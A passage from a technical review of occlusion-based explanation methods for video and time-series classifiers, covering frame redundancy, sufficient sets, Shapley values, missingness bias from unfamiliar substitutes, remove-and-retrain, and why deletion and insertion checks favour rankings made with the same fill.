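| VideoMAE, all frames | 2.0 | 62% |
| R(2+1)D, all frames | 6.0 | 13% |
| R(2+1)D, all frames, children's hearts | 3.4 | 17% |

Replacing the ventricle in only the two traced frames moved the prediction by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing the control region moved it by 0.0182. When the replacement covered every frame, the ventricle had twice the effect of the control region. Han and Kim explain that in the two-frame test, the model could recover the hidden information from the other 30 frames. That test alone would have wrongly suggested that VideoMAE does not use the ventricle.

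That explanation is plausible, but the two tests don't quite prove it. Each frame may instead add a little to the prediction, and the effect of replacing two may be too small to distinguish from the random disturbances caused by the fill. A tester could check by replacing the ventricle in 4, 8 and 16 frames. The effect should grow steadily if each frame makes a small separate contribution, but stay small until few intact frames remain if the frames are redundant.

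The fill probably makes the ventricle brighter, because the ventricle is dark and the fill comes from outside it and leaves out the darkest pixels. This could undermine Han and Kim's claim that the fill measures dependence on the ventricle's structure rather than on its position or brightness. The control region may change less in brightness, which would exaggerate the ventricle's importance. Matching the control by brightness as well as area would reduce this problem. Han and Kim also point out that a model may get the same information from the surrounding heart muscle, in which case replacing the ventricle alone would not reveal the model's dependence on that information.

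The test was developed to check attribution maps, which people usually judge by how well they overlap with experts' tracings. The overlap was 3.55 times the chance level for VideoMAE and 4.20 times for R(2+1)D, a difference of only 18 percent, although the models' dependence on the ventricle differed by a factor of three. Within VideoMAE, a high overlap also barely helped identify the clips in which the model depended on the ventricle. A dependent clip had a higher overlap than a non-dependent one about 52 percent of the time, when chance is 50 percent. VideoMAE's maps also gave the two traced frames almost exactly the share of importance they would have if importance were spread evenly over time.

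### Wider windows and their cost

Several remedies replace more than one frame at a time. For a 16-frame clip, they take the following numbers of runs:

| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, for comparison | 17 |
| Every unbroken window | 137 |
| Every single frame and every pair | 137 |
| Backward selection, one sufficient set | 135 |
| Exact Shapley values for frames | 65,536 |
| Exact Shapley values for five groups | 32, plus the runs needed to form the groups |

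Windows are the easiest to add to an existing test. A window that covers both frames of the maximum model scores 1, although each frame alone scores 0. In the product model, the window also scores 1, but the two frames' separate scores add up to 2. A window score above the sum of its frames' scores therefore suggests redundancy, and a score below the sum suggests that the frames work together. Both effects can occur in the same window and cancel out.

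A window misses copies outside it. If the bow appears in frames 3 and 14, only a window of at least 12 frames covers both, and it also removes everything in between. Testing pairs of frames finds these two, but fails if a third frame also shows the bow. Longer windows also disturb the clip more, so their scores must be compared with those of control windows of the same length, as in the ultrasound study.

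### Backward selection and sufficient sets

Backward selection looks for frames that are enough by themselves. Wijayasingha adapted it from a method that Carter and colleagues developed for text, images and genomic data. It works as follows:

1. Replace each remaining frame in turn, and permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the class probability highest.
2. Repeat until no frames remain. The order of removal ranks the frames from least to most important.
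3. Starting from nothing, restore the frames in reverse order until the probability is within the tolerated drop from the original (10 percent in most of the experiments).
4. Set these frames aside as one sufficient set, and search the rest of the clip for another.

This procedure finds two sufficient sets of one frame each in the maximum model and one sufficient set containing both frames in the product model. It therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though their Shapley values are identical.

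Removing frames one at a time from a 16-frame clip takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs, since removing the last frame involves no choice. Each additional set needs another search of the remaining frames. If every set had three frames, finding four sets would take 135 + 90 + 54 + 27 = 306 runs.

Wijayasingha reports that about one frame in 16 was enough to preserve MC3-18's accuracy on UCF101, and that V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 separate sufficient sets of frames per clip on Something-Something v2. A leave-one-out score near zero is therefore unsurprising for either model. If two sufficient sets share no frames, removing one frame leaves at least one set intact, although the fill may still disturb the prediction.

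The paper also suggests that models with a larger number of sufficient sets are more accurate. V-JEPA 2 had an accuracy of 0.67, while TimeSformer, another transformer, had 1.9 sets per clip and an accuracy of 0.48. This comparison is weak evidence because V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames and TimeSformer only eight, and a longer clip can contain more separate sets regardless of the model's quality.

Some of the preprint's other numbers are probably copying errors. In its comparison of how well different methods' sets preserve the prediction, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer have the same eight values. The average set sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 are also identical at all six tolerances, although the models used different datasets. These figures can't support a comparison between those models until Wijayasingha confirms them.

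The method can also help to explain mistakes. In one clip, someone pretended to put an object into a backpack, but V-JEPA 2 classified the action as really stuffing it in and gave the correct class a probability of only 0.09. When Wijayasingha kept only frames that a search had chosen to favour the correct class, including the moment when the person took the object back out, its probability rose to 0.91. The model could thus recognise the action from some of the frames, although it misclassified the full clip. Because the frames were chosen to favour the correct class, the example doesn't show that the model would normally focus on them.

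Backward selection doesn't find every sufficient set. It makes one irreversible choice at a time, so an early removal can rule out a smaller set. It also requires the sets it finds to have no frames in common. Suppose only frame 3 shows the cupboard open, and any frame from 10 to 16 shows it shut. After finding frames 3 and 12, the search can't find frames 3 and 13, because frame 3 has already been used. The result would suggest a single sufficient set when there are seven such pairs.

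### Shapley values for frames

Price and Damen used their combined model to calculate Shapley values for frames in clips of different lengths. On Something-Something v2, a frame's average contribution steadily declined as the number of frames already present grew, which directly shows redundancy in video. Leave-one-out measures a frame's contribution only when all the other frames are present, which is when the average is lowest.

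Price and Damen also discarded frames from eight-frame clips in order of their Shapley values. On average, four of the eight frames lowered the score of the correct class, and the model could keep its accuracy after losing six. Discarding four frames raised accuracy by 20 percent when Shapley values determined the order, compared with 8 and 7 percent for two gradient-based methods. These gains aren't available in normal use, because ranking the frames this way requires knowing the correct class.

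The choice of method mattered less when frames interacted less, as the toy models would lead us to expect. For the Temporal Relational Network, which combines information across frames, the correlations between Shapley values and the two gradient-based methods were 0.60 and 0.56. For the Temporal Segment Network, which averages the scores of separate frames, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.89.

To reduce computation, Price and Damen rerun only the small networks that combine the frames' features, and they sample sets of frames instead of testing every set. For 16-frame clips, a sample of less than 19 percent of the sets gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact ones. For a 49-frame clip, sampling reduced the number of evaluations from about 10¹⁴ to 49,000. Any training of a combined model requires additional computation. Price and Damen also note that their method scores similar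 frames independently, without using their similarity.

In Wijayasingha's test of restoring frames in order of importance, sampled Shapley values performed much worse than backward selection and about as well as a random order in all four combinations of model and dataset. On V-JEPA 2, for example, the areas under the probability curve were 0.573 for Shapley values, 0.572 for the random order and 0.783 for backward selection. Shapley values may have done poorly because there were too few samples, or because near-duplicate frames had almost equal values. The test also favours backward selection because both use the same kind of replacement.

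### Shapley values for groups of frames

*MoCKEFA* treats similar neighbouring frames as one unit, which reduces both the splitting of credit and the amount of computation. It starts with the first two frames and finds the one that can replace both with the least effect on the model's preference for its top answer. It then adds the next frame and repeats the search. When no single frame can replace the whole group without the effect exceeding a fixed limit, it starts a new group. The chosen frame, called the keyframe, then replaces every frame in its group.

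The Shapley values are calculated for these groups instead of single frames. The average clip in both datasets has between four and seven groups, so an exact calculation needs only 16 to 128 evaluations. However, the paper describes the grouping itself as very computationally demanding.

To compare rankings, *MoCKEFA* removed groups one at a time and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. A good ranking should give a large area when the least important groups go first and a small one when the most important go first:

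| Ranking | UCF101, least important first | UCF101, most important first | Something-Something, least important first | Something-Something, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, single frames | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.471 | 0.439 |
| Shapley values, single frames | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.516 | 0.380 |
| Shapley values, groups | 0.725 | 0.646 | 0.550 | 0.340 |

These Shapley values are approximations that use a hierarchy of neighbouring frames or groups. Exact values for the groups on UCF101 were slightly better, at 0.731 and 0.638. Random removal gave about 0.69 on UCF101 and 0.46 on Something-Something, so occluding single frames was only a little better than chance on UCF101. Redundancy would explain this.

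The advantage of the group values is less certain, because the test was designed around groups. It started from clips that already consisted of repeated keyframes, removed whole groups, and, when the ranking came from single frames, gave each group the average score of its frames. Averaging works poorly when one frame in a group matters much more than the others. A fairer test would also remove single frames from the original clips.

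Grouping neighbouring frames also doesn't solve the problem of distant copies. If the bow disappears and returns later, its two appearances fall into separate groups, and each may score zero when the tester removes one group at a time. Shapley values would split the credit between the two groups. Before interpreting the group scores, a tester can look for groups with similar keyframes, replace them together, and compare the effect with that of replacing the same number of other frames.

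## When the altered input is unlike anything in training

Suppose replacing frame 9 with a black image lowers the probability a classifier assigns to "closing a cupboard" from 0.90 to 0.55. The classifier may have lost evidence that only frame 9 supplied. It may also have handled the clip badly because no training clip had a single black frame in the middle. Both causes can contribute to the drop. An altered input that differs from the training data in this way is called off-distribution.

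### Two effects in one number

Let r be the probability that the classifier would give if it lacked the evidence in S but received nothing unfamiliar. The importance score is then the sum of two effects:

I(S, b) = [f(x) − r] + [r − f(x(S←b))]

The left bracket measures the lost evidence, and the right bracket measures the reaction to the substitute. If r is 0.85, frame 9 supplied little evidence (0.05) and the black image caused most of the drop (0.30). If r is 0.50, frame 9 supplied much more evidence (0.40) and the black image raised the probability by 0.05.

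The test gives only the sum, 0.35, and the equation holds for any value of r. To determine r, the tester needs a reference from outside the test, such as the average output over conditional samples or the output of a second model trained on clips with gaps. These two references can split the same score differently.

If two substitutes contain no trace of the removed frame, both remove the same evidence, so any difference between their scores comes from the substitutes. Suppose frame 9 scores 0.35 with black and 0.15 with grey. The model's reactions to the two substitutes then differ by 0.20, so at least one reaction has a size of 0.10 or more. Equal scores don't rule out such reactions, because both substitutes may disturb the model equally.

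*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the reaction can be. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. Networks of the same design trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. If that figure stands in for r, lost information explains 13 points of the fall and the unfamiliar input explains 63. The split is approximate because the retrained networks may have learned to use pixels that the original network ignored.

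The same kind of damage barely affects other models. When Wang deleted points from point-cloud videos in random order, the predictions hardly changed, possibly because a scattered sample of points still outlines a body.

### Substitutes that look like evidence

A substitute can also push the model towards a particular class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches covering half of each photograph. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in black squares looks somewhat like. Jain and colleagues call this shift missingness bias.

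A substitute can add new evidence to a sequence. A black frame adds cuts to a video, a block of silence can resemble the pause between two songs, and a flat stretch in a heartbeat recording can resemble a stopped heart or a loose electrode. If a classifier sorts power readings into "kettle" and "off", zeros are evidence for "off", so replacing almost any window with zeros lowers the probability of "kettle", even if the window was uninformative.

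The tester can detect this by recording which class gains the lost probability. If a black frame raises the probability of "switching off a light" wherever it appears in the cupboard clip, the black frame itself is probably causing the increase.

*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) explains video classifiers with separate masks for appearance and motion. For the action "wash", the motion mask kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames, but the classifier remained about 90 percent confident. The classifier may recognise washing from a sink or a sponge without needing motion. It may also favour "wash" when a clip contains almost no motion. Running the model on substitute frames alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

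### Higher accuracy with less input

Occlusion can even improve a model's results. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) tested networks that detect singing and networks that recognise handwritten digits. They ranked each input value by the gradient of the loss, then replaced the lowest-ranked values with the dataset average. At some levels of occlusion, both kinds of network did better than on the original inputs. With all ten digits, for example, accuracy rose from 99.03 to 99.6 percent when they replaced 10 percent of the pixels.

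The ranking explains much of this. If g is the gradient of the loss for an input value x, replacing x with c changes the loss by approximately g(c − x). The lowest-ranked values had positive gradients, so lowering them reduces the loss. If g is 2 and x is 0.9, replacing x with 0.1 changes the loss by about −1.6, while replacing it with 1 changes the loss by about +0.2. This fits another of their results, that filling with the highest value in the input reversed the effects of removing high-ranked and low-ranked pixels. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that accuracy depends mainly on whether the edges of the digit survive.

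The loss gradient also depends on the correct label, so the choice of pixels can reveal that label. In a version with only the digits 0 and 1, the researchers replaced 782 of the 784 pixels and accuracy was still 99.5 percent. The two remaining white pixels were in the centre for a 1 and off-centre for a 0. Ordinary users don't know the label, so they couldn't improve a classifier this way.

In the same experiment, filling the 782 pixels with the lowest value instead of the average reduced accuracy from 99.5 to 78.7 percent. The two remaining pixels were the same in both cases, so the 21-point drop came from the fill value.

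*READ* (2026) reports a similar result for video. It used VideoMamba models, which process video as a running scan, and kept the highest-ranked frames while replacing the others with the mean of the clip. Replacing low-ranked frames sometimes improved classification. The removed frames may have been distracting, but the clip mean also contains a faint trace of every frame, so the replacement itself may have helped the models.

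### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a token with a code for its position. The researchers could therefore remove a patch by dropping its token instead of painting the patch black.

Blacking out patches soon changed ResNet-50's predictions, even when the least salient patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. Filling the patches with average or random colours caused similar problems for ResNet-50. Blurring them caused less bias, but the researchers could often still guess what a fully blurred image showed.

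The bias also affected explanations. LIME switches random regions of an image off and fits a linear model to the outputs. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. They then removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the predictions changed. On this test, ResNet-50's explanations did no better than random ones, while those for ViT-S, a transformer, clearly did better. The ViT-S explanations also agreed perfectly across colours, but only because its regions were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no fill colour.

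The main comparison varies both the network and the way patches are removed, so an additional experiment separates the two effects. ViT-S with black patches showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples in which ResNet-50 misclassifies masked pictures but transformers with dropped tokens don't. It concludes that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias at all, but examples can't establish that. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), it isn't known how the bias varies with both the architecture and the variety of the training data. Results for pictures may therefore not predict how a black frame affects a video transformer.

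### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, compare altered inputs with real ones in three ways. A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump K around each of the n real inputs and averages their heights at the altered input z:

p(z) = (1/n) · Σ K(z − xᵢ)

A low density means that few real inputs are nearby. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here compares the distribution of altered inputs with that of real inputs. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also compares whole collections:

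MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 · average k(x, z)

Here x and x′ are real inputs, z and z′ are altered ones, and k measures similarity, which decreases with distance. If the two collections have the same distribution, altered inputs resemble real ones as much as real ones resemble each other, and the MMD is zero.

The researchers kept the parts of each series that their method, TimeX++, marked as important and filled in the rest. This changes far more of the input than replacing one frame. On SeqComb-UV, an artificial dataset of series with 200 time steps, the results were:

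| Fill | Log density (higher is closer) | Kullback–Leibler divergence | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Values drawn from the dataset | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| Output of a trained generator | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Values drawn from the dataset are the worst fill by density and divergence but the best by MMD. In a second dataset, FreqShapes, they were again worst by density and divergence, though their MMD (0.024) was far lower than that of zeros (0.077). This is possibly because a flat stretch near the average is fairly close to many real series, even if no real series is flat. Random draws restore the variety of the dataset as a whole, but each altered series may contain jumps that make it unlike any real one.

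A tester should therefore report more than one measure. None of the three involves the classifier, which may handle an input far from the training data well and a closer one badly, so they can't show how much of an importance score comes from unfamiliarity.

Another experiment in the paper shows the effect on a model's output. The researchers replaced the top-ranked 10 percent of values in several real datasets and measured a transformer's AUROC, for which 0.5 means chance. On Epilepsy, a set of brain recordings, the results were:

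| How the values were chosen | Replaced with the mean | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 | 0.355 |

With TimeX++, changing the fill from the mean to zeros lowered the result by 0.49. Results below 0.5 also need an explanation, since a model with no information would perform at chance. Zeros may look like quiet brain activity and support one of the classes. Alternatively, each method may have removed the evidence for the predicted class and left the evidence against it.

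Zheng, Liu and colleagues treat a larger fall as a sign of a better explanation and describe zeros as the most suitable fill. But the zeros themselves, rather than a better explanation, may cause the larger fall. The choice of fill mattered much less on some other datasets, such as Wafer, where TimeX++ scored 0.410 with the mean and 0.400 with zeros.

### Odd reactions as facts about the model

One can reject the distinction between lost evidence and unfamiliar input altogether. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the drop. A model for which the altered input was familiar would be a different model.

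This view is enough when the question is about the altered input itself. If a surveillance camera sometimes loses a frame and records black, the score with a black frame correctly predicts how the loss will affect the output. The same applies to a sensor that reads zero when it fails, or a recording that someone has tampered with. In these cases, the substitute should match the expected fault or tampering as closely as possible.

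If replacing frame 9 creates an input unlike the training data, a change in the model's output isn't enough to show that the model recognised an action from that frame. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but for unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the network's random initialisation and its designers' settings. They call importance scores based on such outputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey.

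Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance score is the drop in probability when a mask token, which never occurs in this training, replaces the word. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.90, "superb" scores 0.05. If a second training run produces a model that agrees on every real word but gives the mask token 0.20, "superb" scores 0.75. Each score is accurate for its model, but the scores differ only because the models give the mask token different probabilities.

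This is a convincing objection to reading scores as evidence of learning. How much it matters depends on how much scores vary between training runs, which a tester can measure by repeating the occlusion test on several runs of the same model.

### Training the model on masked inputs

If the training data includes masked inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens left. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on text with randomly removed tokens by up to 22.9 points.

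They also compared five ways of removing tokens from models without masked training. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with the mask token worked best. Replacing them with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although such words should look the most natural. A fluent but wrong word can mislead a classifier, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Masked training almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods it was tried with.

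Masked training also changed the importance scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers used random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. The average drop was 56 percentage points in the ordinary models and 32 in the models with masked training. Some of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary models probably came from the unfamiliar input. But masked training may also have taught the models to get more information from the remaining words.

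Jain and colleagues had similar success with images. After they trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, LIME's explanations for it were better than random explanations.

Scores from a model trained with masked frames directly explain the deployed model only if developers deploy that same model. If they train it only to produce explanations, it may rely on different frames than the original model does. The masks used in training should also resemble those in the test, because a model trained on clips with half of the frames missing may still produce odd outputs for a clip with one black frame and 15 real ones.

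### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare methods of ranking pixels. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
2. Replace the top 10 percent with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels, training five networks each time.

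A ranking of features counts as good if accuracy falls quickly as the top-ranked features are removed. In a test with 16 features, only four of them informative, the researchers deliberately ranked the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

Every ROAR result comes from a new network, so ROAR doesn't explain the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed.

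Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a strong reason to doubt that argument. They blurred the importance maps before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The improvement is explained by the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28 percent when one random block of the same size was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, but a large block may hide the bird's whole head.

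The video equivalent would be a ranking that puts neighbouring frames together. It could score well after retraining simply because removing those frames leaves no similar ones nearby. Retraining therefore shows which frames the task requires rather than which ones the original model used.

According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), later researchers identified problems with the fixed fill value and proposed variants called ROAD and Eval-X. ROAD doesn't solve the problem with blur, since blurring improved ROAD's results in 78 of 81 comparisons. Eval-X evaluates with a separate model, so it has the same limitation as ROAR. The two-pixel digits suggest that a retrained network might also learn to infer the class from the pattern of removed pixels.

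R2RISE applies retraining to the frames of demonstrations. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Imitation Learning Through Frames*, study programs that learn to play Atari games from recordings of an expert player. They divide 20 recordings of 1,000 frames into snippets of ten frames, remove a random selection and train a new player on the rest. After 100 such rounds, the importance of a frame is

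S(frame) = (1 / (N · p)) · Σ Rᵢ · mᵢ(frame)

where N is the number of rounds, p is the proportion of frames kept, Rᵢ is the new player's average game score in round i, and mᵢ is 1 if the frame stayed and 0 if it didn't. A frame ranks highly if players who trained with it did well.

In Breakout, players that trained on the top-ranked half of the frames scored higher than those that trained on the bottom half. But the method estimates 2,000 snippet scores from only 100 rounds, with one training run per round, so chance differences between runs can affect the map. The method is also too slow if training a single player takes days.

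R2RISE avoids unfamiliar inputs because the trained player always sees the normal game. However, its scores measure how useful a frame is for learning, whereas an occlusion test measures which frames a trained player relies on when it chooses an action.

### Skipping tokens

Dropping a frame's tokens doesn't change the model's weights or add a false picture. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so they retain their original timing, unlike the frames in a shortened clip.

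Dropping tokens explains the original model, but the shorter list of tokens can itself be unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second ViT-S with half of its tokens missing. It reacted to removed patches in much the same way as the original, which suggests that the original needed no extra training. The results of Hase and colleagues for text are less reassuring. They blocked attention to the removed tokens, which has a similar effect to dropping them, and their BERT models became considerably more accurate on such inputs after masked training. A tester with a video transformer should therefore compare it with a version trained on missing tokens instead of relying on the results for pictures.

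Convolutional networks can't skip part of a picture, because their filters need a complete grid. Dropping tokens also doesn't work for learned masks with values between 0 and 1, since a token is either present or absent.

### Correcting the output

MCal, the calibration method in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, corrects for missingness bias by adjusting the model's outputs without changing the network. It requires logits, which many commercial language models don't provide. The corrected scores describe the original model together with the correction.

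The other remedy is to subtract the effect of a control region. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) uses a ratio instead. It blurs the frame that seems most important to a language model describing faces in video, then blurs random frames from the same clip, and divides the first rate of changed answers by the second. A frame with a ratio above 1 counts as causally important. But the ratio doesn't show the size of the effect, since changes in 2 and 1 percent of cases give the same ratio as changes in 60 and 30 percent.

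Comparing against a control does explain the original model, but it corrects only for disturbance that is the same at the tested and control positions. The Epilepsy results show how this correction can fail. With randomly chosen values as the control, the effect of removing TimeX++'s top-ranked values is 0.939 − 0.845 = 0.094 when the mean replaces them and 0.940 − 0.355 = 0.585 when zeros do. Zeros were harmless in random positions, so subtracting the control removed almost none of the difference between the two fills.

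## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

An occlusion test produces a ranking even when the scores are meaningless. To check a ranking, researchers usually replace more and more frames in ranked order and record the output at each step.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A tester makes a deletion curve as follows:

1. Run the model on the original clip and record the output.
2. Replace the top-ranked frame with a substitute and record the new output.
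3. Replace the next frame too, without restoring the first, and record the output again.
4. Continue until no original frame remains.
5. Calculate the area under the curve. The average height of its points will do.

A good ranking makes the output fall early in a deletion curve, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a clip made entirely of substitutes and restores the original frames, most important first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

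Take again the clip with the values 5, 8 and 1, for which the model's output is twice frame 1, plus frame 2, plus frame 3. Occlusion with zeros ranked the frames 1, 2, 3. Deleting them in that order, again with zeros, gives the outputs 19, 9, 1 and 0, which average 7.25. Occlusion with the median, 5, ranked the frames 2, 1, 3 by signed score. Deleting them in that order with zeros gives 19, 11, 1 and 0, which average 7.75. The ranking made with zeros looks better, but only until the check itself fills with 5:

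| Ranking | Deletion, filling with 0 | Insertion, filling with 0 | Deletion, filling with 5 | Insertion, filling with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (made with 0) | 7.25 | 11.75 | 18.50 | 20.50 |
| 2, 1, 3 (made with 5) | 7.75 | 11.25 | 17.75 | 21.25 |

Each ranking wins on both curves when the check uses the substitute that produced it.

### Why the check is circular

In a weighted sum, replacing frame i with the substitute b lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), and that drop stays in the deletion curve at every later step. The deletion area is therefore smallest when the check replaces the frames with the largest drops first. These drops are the occlusion scores for the same b, so in such a model no ranking can give a smaller deletion area than occlusion with the check's own substitute.

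*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted December 2025) gives a similar proof. It shows that occlusion and integrated gradients are both optimal for a linear model and a fill of zero. It also claims that the plain gradient becomes optimal when the check adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each value, but that claim seems to contain a sign error. Such noise raises each value by ½ on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and starting with the smallest weights gives the smallest area. In the three-frame clip, starting with frame 1, which has the largest weight, gives an average area of 20.125, while leaving it until last gives 19.875. The best order still depends on the fill after this correction.

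Picard and colleagues compared methods of ranking pixels on ResNet-50, using 14,000 explanations and 11 fills, including zero, the mean, the median, noise and shuffled pixels. Under deletion, the order of the methods changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could make a favoured method win by choosing the fill.

Insertion gave a much steadier order, but possibly for a reason that has little to do with the original prediction. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were unfamiliar by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. An insertion curve starts with nothing but substitute, so it favors whichever method makes the image familiar to the network fastest.

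They also found that fills which removed more information made the images more unfamiliar. Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, can fail to remove the evidence. For example, if a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, an inpainting tool will replace the snow with more snow. They instead compute, for each network, an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. This gave a better compromise than the other fills, though the image may still not be neutral when used as a patch.

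### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the comparison independent of the fill. They tested gradients and closely related methods with 40 versions of the check, combining five fills, two image networks and four region sizes, and ran each version on 100 photographs. Removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods across the 40 versions. Removing the least influential regions first, which creates the same images as insertion but in reverse order, produced 23 different rankings.

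Their explanation starts from a random ranking. Let r be its average area, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect deletion curve can improve on chance by at most r, and a perfect insertion curve by at most 1 − r. With a harsh fill, r might be 0.2, so every deletion curve falls quickly and the methods are hard to tell apart, while insertion has 0.8 to work with. A gentle fill has the opposite effect. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the deletion area from the insertion area:

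SRG = insertion area − deletion area

On the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), a random ranking scores zero on average and the maximum is 1, whatever r is. Under SRG, the 40 versions ranked the methods in only seven different orders, and the remaining disagreements were about the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

The subtraction removes the effect of a high or low r, but a ranking still has an advantage when the check uses the same fill that produced it. In the three-frame clip, the ranking made with zeros scores 4.5 against the other ranking's 3.5 when the check fills with zeros, but 2.0 against 3.5 when it fills with 5. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by calculating Shapley values with each of four fills and checking each set of values with all four. In three of the four checks, the values calculated with the matching fill scored best. In the fourth, they were only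 0.0015 behind the best.

How much this matters depends on the gap between methods. When the check filled regions from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with the mean colour had 0.40. The best competing method, which passes relevance backward through the network, had 0.35. Using the mean colour therefore reduced the Shapley values' lead by more than half, from 0.12 to 0.05.

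Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG comparison with ten fills and 12 methods, and found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. It may also matter that the 40-version comparison left out occlusion-based methods, which gain most from a matching fill. SRG is worth reporting, but it doesn't justify running the check with only one substitute.

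### Time series and the class of the substitute

Checks of rankings on time series often replace points with zeros. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) set whole series to zero and restored points in ranked order until 90 percent of the predictions matched the original ones. On FordA, a set of sensor recordings that a model sorts into two classes, the occlusion ranking needed 43 percent of the points, integrated gradients 70 percent and the plain gradient 88 percent. They concluded that methods that alter the input did better overall. But a check that fills with zeros favours methods that do the same. Even so, occlusion did worse than integrated gradients on a set of gesture recordings, where it needed 33 percent of the points and integrated gradients needed 12 percent.

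Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, varied the fill. They tested seven ranking methods on three datasets with 16 ways of altering the series, nine for single points and seven for windows a tenth as long as the series. Starting with the top-ranked values, they replaced up to three quarters of each series and counted how many predictions changed. Some of the counts for FordA, out of 3,601 series, were:

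| Fill used in the check | Occlusion | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP (sampled Shapley values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, single points | 2,029 | 1,744 | 1,743 |
| Zeros, windows | 1,807 | 1,743 | 1,743 |
| Values below the normal range, single points | 1,636 | 1,743 | 1,743 |
| Values below the normal range, windows | 1,639 | 2,088 | 2,049 |

Occlusion ranked first of the seven methods when the test filled with zeros and last when it filled with abnormally low windows. The software library that Schlegel and Keim used also fills with zeros by default in its occlusion method, so this could be the circularity again. But occlusion came last on the other two datasets with every fill, so a matching fill doesn't guarantee a high rank.

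With each of the nine single-point fills, from the highest value in the data to the lowest, the six methods other than occlusion changed the predictions for between 1,743 and 1,746 series, almost half of the total. After enough replacements, the network probably gives every series the same class, so only the predictions for series that started in the other class change, and the order of replacement hardly matters.

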